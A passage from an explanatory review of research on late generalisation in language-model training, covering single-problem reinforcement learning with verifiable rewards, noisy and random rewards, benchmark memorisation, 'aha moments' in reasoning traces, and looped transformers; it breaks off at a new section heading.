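The order of events also differs from grokking. A network that groks memorises before it generalises, but here the clearest sign of overfitting, the gibberish, appeared long after the model had generalised. Before training, the model was already very likely to carry out every step of the sail problem except the last. Of 128 attempts, 57.8 per cent ended in 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3 per cent ended in 12.8, the answer that earned a reward. Much of what the model had to learn from this problem was to give the answer key's slightly wrong value.

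### What the ablation rules out

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gains were grokking by removing parts of the training objective. The policy gradient makes rewarded answers more probable. The KL term penalises drift from the original model, and the entropy bonus favours a more even spread of probability over possible next tokens, which makes the answers more varied. The table gives the best MATH500 score that each version reached when trained on the sail problem.

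| Parts of the objective in use | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient | 71.8 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL term | 70.8 |
| All four | 74.8 |
| Policy gradient, entropy bonus | 75.6 |
| Weight decay, KL term | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |

The scores of 39.0 and 39.8 are about what the untrained model gets at the other numerical precision, so weight decay and the KL term did not improve accuracy by themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient drives the improvement, and that this distinguishes the improvement from grokking, which depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay.

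The result rules out weight decay as the cause, because the model reached 71.8 per cent without any. It gives little evidence about what stronger weight decay might do, because the weight decay tested was weak enough that switching it on or off barely changes the training. At a learning rate of 0.000001 and weight decay of 0.01, the decay timescale is 100 million updates. The whole run had about 16,000 updates, enough to shrink the weights by 0.016 per cent.

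Some accounts of grokking don't require weight decay, and an ablation of the objective can't rule out those that rely on a late switch to new features or on gradient descent's own bias towards simple solutions.

The table also compares best scores, most of which come from the early rise, so the shape of the curves is the relevant evidence for the late rise. Without the entropy bonus, the model improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average over the benchmarks, and sampling the training answers more randomly added another 0.8. The late rise therefore seems to depend on the variety of the model's own attempts. Modular addition has no counterpart to this variety, because the network trains on a fixed table of sums. Wang and colleagues are probably right that this isn't grokking, but the missing lag is a stronger reason than the weight-decay test.

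### Why learning continues near 100 per cent

Under GRPO, a group of eight correct answers produces no policy gradient, but a model with accuracy near 100 per cent still fails occasionally. If one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is about −2.65 and that of each correct answer is about +0.38, so a rare failure produces a strong correction. At a success rate of 99.5 per cent, about five of the 128 groups in a batch would contain a failure.

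The entropy bonus keeps causing such failures by pushing the model to vary its answers. Wang and colleagues found that the policy gradient did not drop to zero after step 100. They conjecture that the solved problem acts as a check on exploration, because the policy gradient suppresses new ways of reasoning that break a solution the model already had. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

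This would explain why training continues to change the model, but not why the changes help on other problems. The gibberish shows that poor reasoning can pass the check.

### More reward without better test scores

Conversely, training reward can rise with little benefit on the test. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that repeatedly discarded most of what the model had learned.

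A layer's weights form a large matrix, and training adds a matrix of changes to it. The matrix of changes can be written as a sum of rank-1 components, which are matrices whose rows are all multiples of a single row. One component of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can therefore be stored as about 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Every ten steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the largest component of the change in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and continued training from there.

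They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number puzzles and with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school math problems. Ordinary GRPO earned much more reward on the training problems than the version that discarded components, but its test accuracy was only marginally higher. They call this implicit reward overfitting, because keeping those components raised the reward without a comparable gain on new problems.

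"Overfitting" may overstate the result, since ordinary GRPO still did slightly better on the test. Its extra reward was of little use, but it wasn't harmful. The discarded components were also at least partly useful. Models trained without them did clearly worse on a safety benchmark, and keeping only the largest components of an already trained Qwen2.5-7B model lowered its MMLU score from 74.3 to 71.2.

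Training reward is an awkward measure of fit for studying late generalisation, because a model can do almost as well on new problems as one trained with ordinary GRPO while its training reward stays well below that model's. A rising reward also doesn't mean that better test scores will follow.

### Learning to finish the answer

Formatting seems to explain much of the early rise, because accuracy and the share of boxed answers climbed together in the table of checkpoints. To measure this, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model whenever the scoring program could find an answer, whether or not it was correct. With the sail problem, this reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for a reward for correctness. Both figures come from the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks. Format alone can therefore produce about four fifths of the gain on MATH500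 and about two thirds of the average gain over the six benchmarks.

When another language model judged the untrained model's responses without regard to the box, the score was almost the same, 35.8 per cent, so correct answers written outside the box explain little of the low score. A better explanation may be that about 40 per cent of the model's responses on MATH500 ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer.

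The entropy bonus alone, with no reward, raised accuracy to 63.4 per cent within 20 steps, but then the outputs became random and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that this brief gain also came from repaired formatting, since it is close to the gain from the format reward.

Most of the ability that training brought out was already in the model. With its weights unchanged, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 59.0 per cent when the prompt included the sail problem and a model-written solution as an example.

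Formatting doesn't explain the small late rise, because the share of boxed answers was flat or falling after step 60. Nor does it explain the 7.4-point gap on MATH500 between the two rewards. When the team reduced the sail problem to its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the model reached only 65.4 per cent even with a reward for correctness. The model apparently practised something useful on the longer problem besides the format.

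### Wrong answer keys

If a model improves even when trained on wrong answers, its gains may not come from learning to solve the training problems. Wang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, which the model sometimes guessed, and it learned to give 4. It still scored 57.0 per cent on MATH500, well above where it started. When they instead used a large number that the model never guessed, it scored 64.4 per cent, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. The wrong answer that the model could learn therefore led to a lower score than the one that never earned a reward.

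This helps explain why large training sets tolerate so many errors. When the team replaced 60 per cent of the answers in the set of 1,209 problems with random wrong ones, MATH500 accuracy fell only from 73.6 to 71.8 per cent. With 90 per cent replaced, it was 67.8 per cent. The model rarely produces the random wrong answer, so most of the mislabelled problems give no signal rather than a misleading one. Even at 90 per cent, about 120 problems still have correct answers.

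Flipped rewards are more damaging, because wrong answers then earn credit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a formula for random errors. If the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the learning signal shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* of its normal size. Flipping 40 per cent of rewards leaves a fifth of the signal, and flipping half leaves none.

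In one cited experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. With 50 per cent flipped, it learned nothing. The formula is less reliable for other models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In the same series of experiments, they report gains of 24.1 points for incorrect labels, 26.0 for a single training problem and 13.8 for a format reward.

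Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they must bring out something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point in particular to the habit of writing code as part of the reasoning without running it, which rose from 65 to over 90 per cent of answers. They attribute this to clipping, a GRPO rule that limits how much an update can change a token's probability, often to 20 per cent of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the upper limit restrains only less likely tokens. Training could then drift towards what the model already tends to write.

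In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) switched off clipping to test whether it caused the improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping also affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G answers are correct, random rewards reduce the total credit those answers should receive by an expected n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so it can't by itself explain why strong models benefit more. They add that in strong models a smaller share of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers.

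In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that how much a model gains from random rewards depends on what it learned in pretraining, as well as on the number of accidental rewards. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used better data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more on average, whichever of the two had written the answers.

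This is a warning about RLVR in general, but it doesn't explain the single-problem result, because Chen and colleagues found no comparable gain from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model Wang and colleagues used.

### Benchmark questions the model already knew

Some of the Qwen gains may come from recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it completed no questions exactly.

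Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, and gave partial credit for answers that came close. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. They conclude that random rewards had worked on MATH500 by helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

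But Mao and colleagues saw large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, though only in a few runs. Wu and colleagues plot just two runs with random rewards for each problem length, so the two findings may be compatible.

Leaked questions probably don't account for all of the single-problem result either. Given the first 60 per cent of each question in Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4 per cent of the questions. Training on the sail problem raised the smaller model's accuracy on this set from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent, while training with the format reward raised it to 22.1 per cent. The difference is about 21 problems, which neither formatting nor leakage readily explains, assuming that the two Qwen models saw similar pretraining text.

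### Luck of the seed

In their experiment with stored answers, Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint 16 times on each set of answers. When the later OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain across all 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The best run accounts for nearly all of that average. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average, so a single run would most likely have shown no noticeable effect.

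Correct rewards should make training more consistent, so scores probably vary less between runs in ordinary RLVR. Still, Wang and colleagues report single scores without a range over seeds, and it would take repeated runs to establish a late gain of 3.4 points. Their early gains are much larger and appeared with many different training problems.

### Which effects appear in other model families?

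| Effect | Qwen2.5 models | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the sail problem | Math-1.5B: average rises from 17.6 to 35.0 | Llama-3.2-3B: 17.5 to 19.0 |
| Entropy bonus alone | Math-1.5B: MATH500 rises from 36.0 to 63.4 | Llama-3.2-3B: 40.8 to 47.8 |
| Random rewards | Math-7B gains 21.4 points on MATH500 | Often no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2, but gains in a distilled Llama |
| Flipped rewards | 7B tolerates 40 per cent | Llama-3.1-8B collapses at 30 per cent |
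| Completing MATH500 questions from the first 60 per cent | Math-7B: 54.6 per cent | Llama-3.1-8B: 3.8 per cent |

The distilled Llama was trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues trained it further without clipping in one run, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when training became unstable around step 150.

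Training on all 1,209 problems raised Llama-3.2-3B's average only to 19.8, so its small gain from a single problem doesn't mean that one problem is a poor training set for it. Llama had less to gain from this kind of training because it had fewer unfinished answers to fix. Only about 2 per cent of its responses on MATH500 ended in repetition.

The late rise is the least robust of these findings. In almost all of the Llama runs, test scores began to fall before step 200. When a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the sail problem alone, its test scores fell after about 100 steps, but they kept improving for longer when it trained on 4 or 16 problems.

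A better test of late generalisation would start from a model that already finishes its answers in the right format. Researchers could train it on one problem with several seeds, and test every checkpoint on newly generated problems. If accuracy kept rising long after the model had solved the training problem, they could examine its internal computations for a change in how it reasons.

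## Are "aha moments" in chains of thought a sudden generalisation?

People use "aha moment" to mean either a habit of reconsidering that appears suddenly during training or a sudden insight that corrects a single answer. Only the habit could be grokking, since the model's weights don't change while it writes an answer. There is only weak evidence that either is sudden, although strong models do sometimes correct themselves partway through an answer.

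### What DeepSeek reported

The phrase "aha moment" became popular through R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek presented in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags.

In the famous example, an intermediate checkpoint of the model was asked to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." An early version of DeepSeek's paper, quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), called this an aha moment for the researchers as well as the model.

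After the announcement, however, the model squares both sides as it did the first time, so the excerpt doesn't show an insight. A real insight would be to call the inner root y. Then y² = a + x and x² = a − y, so y² − x² = x + y. Dividing by x + y gives y − x = 1, which leaves an ordinary quadratic equation. DeepSeek's excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model found this or any other shortcut.

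The version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also makes a claim about training. It describes the aha moment as "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'". In the company's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

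Longer answers may explain part of both findings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the same 500 mathematics problems to R1-Zero and its base model, and R1-Zero's correct answers were eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, a five- to sevenfold rise needn't mean that the model reflected more often for a given length of text. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and says that accuracy and answer length jumped as a result. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to them.

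Apart from that jump, accuracy seems to have risen at different speeds for different problems. R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent on the three easiest of five difficulty levels in a standard mathematics test. It improved from about 78 to 95 per cent on the fourth level and from about 55 to 90 per cent on the hardest. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

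This doesn't look like grokking. The 10,400-step run went through the training questions only 1.6 times, so the model had little chance to memorise them, and its held-out scores didn't stay low while it learned the training set.

The steady growth in answer length may have a cause other than better reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that common implementations of GRPO divide each answer's score by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer scores −1, its penalty is 0.001 per token at 1,000 tokens but only 0.00025 at 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related bias, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. But the division favours shorter correct answers, so it can't explain why R1-Zero's correct answers also grew.

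### Reflection before reinforcement learning

When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, its answers already included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the base models they tried, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, showed some reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened an existing behaviour.

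The count used 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with GPT-4o-mini as a second check. It excluded "wait" because that word gave too many false alarms. The examples show that the base model could produce the word, but not how often it did.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. It examined 18 reinforcement learning runs whose base models hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model with 32 billion parameters went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while writing "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format, but its final score shows that a model can become very good at these problems while hardly ever writing the word.

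In most cases, "wait" came from the training data. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote the word about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4 times after the next stage, whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12, but when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell slightly.

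They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", so that it wrote the word about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had stopped writing the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make the word more common or eliminate it, and accuracy can rise in both cases. All of these models were much smaller than R1-Zero, which might have behaved differently.

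The word "wait" can still be a sign that the model is reacting to an error. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47 per cent of the partial solutions with an error and 20 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 74 and 25 per cent. The model had become better at reacting to errors, though it also wrote "wait" more often when no error had been inserted. This is an improvement in one part of self-correction, but the test did not measure whether the model went on to fix the mistake.

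### A search through a million answers

The most thorough test of whether sudden changes of approach improve answers is by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They use "shift" for any point where a model abandons one approach for another, and reserve "aha moment" for something stricter. A problem and a checkpoint count as an aha moment if they meet three conditions:

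- At every earlier checkpoint, the share of correct answers to the problem was below δ₁.
- At every earlier checkpoint, the share of answers containing a shift was below δ₂.
- At this checkpoint, the answers with a shift are more accurate than all the answers together, by more than δ₃.

Suppose a model fails a problem at every checkpoint up to step 450 and never shifts its approach. At step 500 it solves the problem in two of eight attempts, and these are the only two attempts in which it shifts. Accuracy is 100 per cent in the attempts with a shift and 25 per cent overall, so the checkpoint qualifies.

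They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO for 1,000 steps each on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They tested a checkpoint every 50 steps, sampling eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which control how random the answers are. This produced 723,200 answers. They collected another 320,000 on mathematics from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer contained a shift.

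Only 6.31 per cent of the answers contained a shift, and shifts didn't become more common during training. The stricter definition applied to 1.79 per cent of samples from the main model. Even that may be too high, because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro set δ₃ barely above zero. With eight answers per problem, one answer that contains a shift and is correct by luck can be enough to meet the definition.

The main model's answers were correct 2.57 per cent of the time when they contained a shift and 16.44 per cent of the time when they did not. This comparison is misleading because about 83 per cent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The results on MATH500 alone are more informative.

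| Model | Answers with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.51 | 33.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.96 | 20.4 | 54.3 |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, are hard to trust. DeepSeek reports that the model scored 97.3 per cent on the same benchmark, so something in this test probably lowered its score, perhaps the limit on answer length or the strict matching of answers. A separate analysis in the same paper found shifts in at most 0.25 per cent of the model's answers, which is also hard to reconcile with the table.

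### Do shifts cause errors, or do errors cause shifts?

Hard problems may lead to both shifts in approach and wrong answers, which would make shifts look harmful even if they had no effect. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy problems and changes its approach in 1 per cent of its answers to them. It solves 10 per cent of hard problems and changes its approach in 9 per cent of those answers. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, accuracy would be 18 per cent with a shift and 52 per cent without, even if shifts had no effect on whether the model was right.

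d'Aliberti and Ribeiro allowed for this with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. For the main model on mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3, so differences between problems account for more than half of it. The remaining gap may not be an effect of the shifts either. When a model attempts the same problem several times, an attempt that has already gone wrong gives it more reason to reconsider than one that is going well.

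Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for R1-Zero itself. They sampled 100 answers to each question that had prompted reflection, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This is roughly what one would expect if reflection made little difference on average, and it doesn't support the idea that reflection does harm.

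The models d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained also learned rather little. On mathematics, the main model improved from 31 to 35 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6 to 66.4 and Llama from 40.2 to 48.4. On Rush Hour, the main model hardly improved. By contrast, R1-Zero gained over 60 points on AIME in a run ten times as long. A habit that develops only during long, successful training could easily be missing from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's runs. From the start of training, their prompts also invited the model to reconsider, which left less for training to add.

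The finding that shifts didn't become more common also depends on GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o agreed well with human raters on mathematics (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but Kou and colleagues show that a judge with decent agreement can still get a trend wrong. In their sample of 60 sentences from Olmo 3, human experts found that the share of sentences with a revision rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent over reinforcement learning, while one model judge found that it fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent. A second model judge got the direction right. The sample was small and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a different judge, so this is a reason for caution but doesn't refute their finding.

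### Reconsidering on request

Mathematics answers with a shift were no more accurate than those without one, even when the model was unsure. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of answers, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate, although this difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the problem.

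Asking the model to reconsider worked better. Running every problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised accuracy on MATH500 from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, a gain of 8.41 points. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been uncertain. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and barely changed on Rush Hour.

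This shows that a small model can often improve on its first answer to a mathematics problem, even if it rarely does so unprompted. It is weak evidence of sudden insight, because some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

### Evidence that reflection helps

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding Aha Moments*. They compared four models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, using logic puzzles about who is lying and arithmetic puzzles such as making 90 from 2, 26 and 38. As the puzzles got harder, models more often suffered what Yang and colleagues call reasoning collapse, in which they mixed languages, repeated the same words, or kept repeating the same argument until they ran out of space. The models trained on R1's answers were better at avoiding this.

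Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of easy and hard problems. These became easier to tell apart in later layers of the ordinary models, but in the reflective models they started out distinct and then became more alike. They suggest that reflection leads the model to represent hard problems as simpler.

Both results are hard to attribute to reflection because the two groups of models differ in much more than whether they reflect. DeepSeek had trained the reflective models on about 800,000 examples, which would also have changed the length and style of their answers and perhaps their skill at such puzzles. To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would have to suppress it in one model and see whether that model collapsed more often.

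Kou and colleagues cite one such intervention, in which blocking words like "wait" only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. They also cite Boppana and others (2026), who used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, and found that the text changed direction where the probes detected a change in the model's beliefs. The two findings are compatible, because a model's beliefs can change even if the word that marks the change has no effect.

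Newer and stronger models do correct themselves to some extent. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 picture puzzles in which the solver has to reinterpret shapes, positions or sounds to find a phrase. Where they could compare a model's first and final answers, the final answer was correct more often for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8 per cent of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9 per cent of its right ones to wrong ones. Nearly all of its corrections came with a change of interpretation that improved its reasoning.

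How often changes of this type occur depends on the task. Guo, Qin and colleagues counted 0.53 per picture puzzle, 0.32 per AIME problem and only 0.03 per MATH500 problem. A study based on MATH500 will therefore find few of them, partly because MATH500 problems rarely require a new approach.

The same models often failed to use what they found. Depending on the model, they dropped between 7.7 and 60.2 per cent of the better interpretations they had found. Of the answers in which a model identified a contradiction, 32.7 to 66.9 per cent had no useful revision afterwards. Guo, Qin and colleagues also restarted some answers from the point where the model had identified a contradiction. Removing the earlier reasoning made the model much less likely to keep its wrong answer but only slightly more likely to find the right one.

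These counts are based on the reasoning the models show. GPT-5.6 Sol showed an average of about 105 characters per puzzle, compared with 19,000 for Kimi K3, so its visible reasoning was probably a short summary. The comparison between first and final answers is therefore more reliable for models that show their full reasoning.

### Which criteria can apply within one answer?

The rise criterion is the easiest of the four to adapt. Researchers could cut a response off at many points, let the model continue 100 times from each, and plot the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If that share stayed near 5 per cent for 2,000 tokens and jumped to 90 per cent after one sentence, that sentence could fairly be called an insight. A slow increase would suggest that the model had been making progress before it wrote "wait".

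Fit and lag don't apply, because no training takes place during an answer, and cause applies only in part. Probes and interventions could show that a different computation produces the answer after the shift. But when a model switches from a familiar method to a better one halfway through an answer, its weights already support both, and it may well start the next problem with the wrong method again.

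## Can more computation at inference replace late generalisation?

Extra computation at inference can replace some of what a model would otherwise have to learn in training. This works when the model has already learned the individual steps and the difficulty is in chaining them. Extra computation can't supply a step the model never learned, and too much of it can make answers worse.

For example, to directly answer the two-hop question about the birthplace of the performer of "Imagine", a transformer needs a second copy of the birthplace in its later layers. Small networks built such copies only after very long training. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, it doesn't need the second copy. Running the same layers again on the model's internal state has a similar effect without the model having to write anything.

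### Running the same layers again

A transformer that reuses its layers in this way is called looped, or recurrent-depth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained such networks from scratch on the same numbers of invented facts that Wang, Yue and colleagues had used for two-hop reasoning, and again kept 5 per cent of the single facts out of all combinations. The repeated block had four layers and about 28 million weights. Each network ran the block one, two, four or eight times on every example, in both training and testing.

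With one pass, the network never learned to combine the isolated facts. It learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. Training with four passes also took less time overall, although each step required more computation. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers has the same effective depth as two passes through four layers and about twice as many weights, but it never combined the isolated facts, however long it trained.

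The four-pass network learned in three stages, generalising only after a lag. It fitted its training examples after roughly 100 epochs, while failing on everything else. It then learned new combinations of facts that it had seen in other combinations. It started to combine the isolated facts only when it was nearly perfect on these new combinations.

Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads the internal state after each layer by passing it through the network's output layer. In the first stage, the two-pass network answered training questions correctly, but the bridge entity (Lennon, in the example) could not be read reliably from its state. Later, the bridge entity appeared in the state before the answer did. On isolated facts, the ordinary transformer found the bridge entity only at about layer 7 of 8, too late to look up anything else. The group also found causal evidence: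 after they disrupted the first hop, restoring the original state at any single layer of the looped network's first pass affected the final answer.

Looping did not replace late generalisation in this experiment, since the network still needed thousands of epochs to generalise. But it let the network find a general solution that the ordinary network never found, as sharing weights between the upper and lower layers did in Wang and colleagues' work.

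### More passes than in training

In a further experiment, Kohli and colleagues added passes after training had ended. During training, the networks had to follow chains of facts, starting with two hops. Whenever a network reached 95 per cent on held-out chains of a given length, they added chains one hop longer.

With the same number of passes as in training, every network did poorly on chains longer than those it had learned. Extra passes helped only networks trained with more than four passes. A network trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops and could handle 17 with extra passes. One trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops and could handle 24. Some of that difference came from the eight-pass network's longer training chains, so the group also trained networks on chains of at most 12 hops. The six-pass network then reached 14 hops and the eight-pass network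 reached 19.

One network, trained with a random number of passes between two and eight, needed over 1.3 million training steps to generalise to chains of up to four hops, but fewer than 8,000 more for each further hop up to 19. This is the clearest link between grokking and computation at inference. The network learns the rule for following one fact to the next during long training, and extra passes then apply that rule more times than training required.

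The gains from extra passes have a limit. As the number of passes increased, the correct answer's lead over its closest rival grew and then shrank. The peak lead was smaller for longer chains, so the hardest questions had the least room for error. The network trained with a random number of passes stopped improving after about 15 passes. Kohli and colleagues got good results from a rule that ends the loop once the network's predictions have stopped changing and its confidence in them is high.

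In an earlier version of the experiment, networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, a much stronger result. The group then replaced parts of the network's internal state on a 60-hop chain and found that only the last few relations affected the answer, because in that dataset the end of a chain nearly determined the answer. They removed this shortcut by rebuilding the facts so that each relation pairs every entity with a different one.

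The results also varied with the random seed when the group used a standard initialisation. Of five networks trained with five passes, one gained nothing from extra passes, and others improved and then got worse as passes were added. The main experiments avoided much of this by initialising each block to leave its input unchanged. Even the larger networks had only six or eight layers in the block, or about 40 to 60 million weights, and every entity was a single token. Kohli and colleagues don't claim that the findings carry over directly to large language models.

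### Why a loop can run too long

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically why extra loops first help and then hurt. Their simplified transformer has to decide which points in a network are linked, directly or through other points. Each loop triples the distance that information travels, to 27 links after three loops and 729 after six.

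The model's state mixes real information about the links with a uniform background in which every pair of points looks equally connected. After t loops, the real information has weight γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2), where γ is a number the model learns. Training with a fixed number of loops leaves γ slightly below 1 whenever those loops are too few to fully cover the training examples, because mixing in a little of the background reduces the remaining error.

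If γ is 0.995, the real information has a weight of 0.94 after three loops, 0.16 after six and 0.004 after seven. A bias that hardly matters at the training depth therefore dominates a few loops later, and the model starts to predict connections that don't exist. In one of the team's experiments, a model trained with three loops on chains of four points mapped chains of 16 points perfectly with six loops. It missed connections when run with fewer loops and predicted false ones when run with more.

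### Looped language models

Larger looped models exist, but the evidence for them concerns efficiency rather than grokking. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) between a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary 24-layer model, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). This fits the two-hop results, since looping helps a model chain steps but leaves fewer weights for storing facts.

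Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought of m steps in m loops. Le and colleagues point out that the proof gives the model m additional token positions, a wider internal state and more attention heads, so it doesn't show that loops alone can replace written reasoning.

Results from late 2026 are encouraging for reasoning but less so for text prediction. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model came close to an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, with 37 per cent of the parameters and the same computation per answer. However, the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes adding loops to existing models of up to 30 billion parameters. The larger models improved on every benchmark, but a 1.7-billion-parameter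 model's gains levelled off beyond five loops. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) reports a training loss 1.53 per cent higher for its looped model than for a model with independent layers, and does not settle whether looping helps more with multi-step reasoning. None of these results shows that looped models memorise first and generalise later.

### Longer written reasoning

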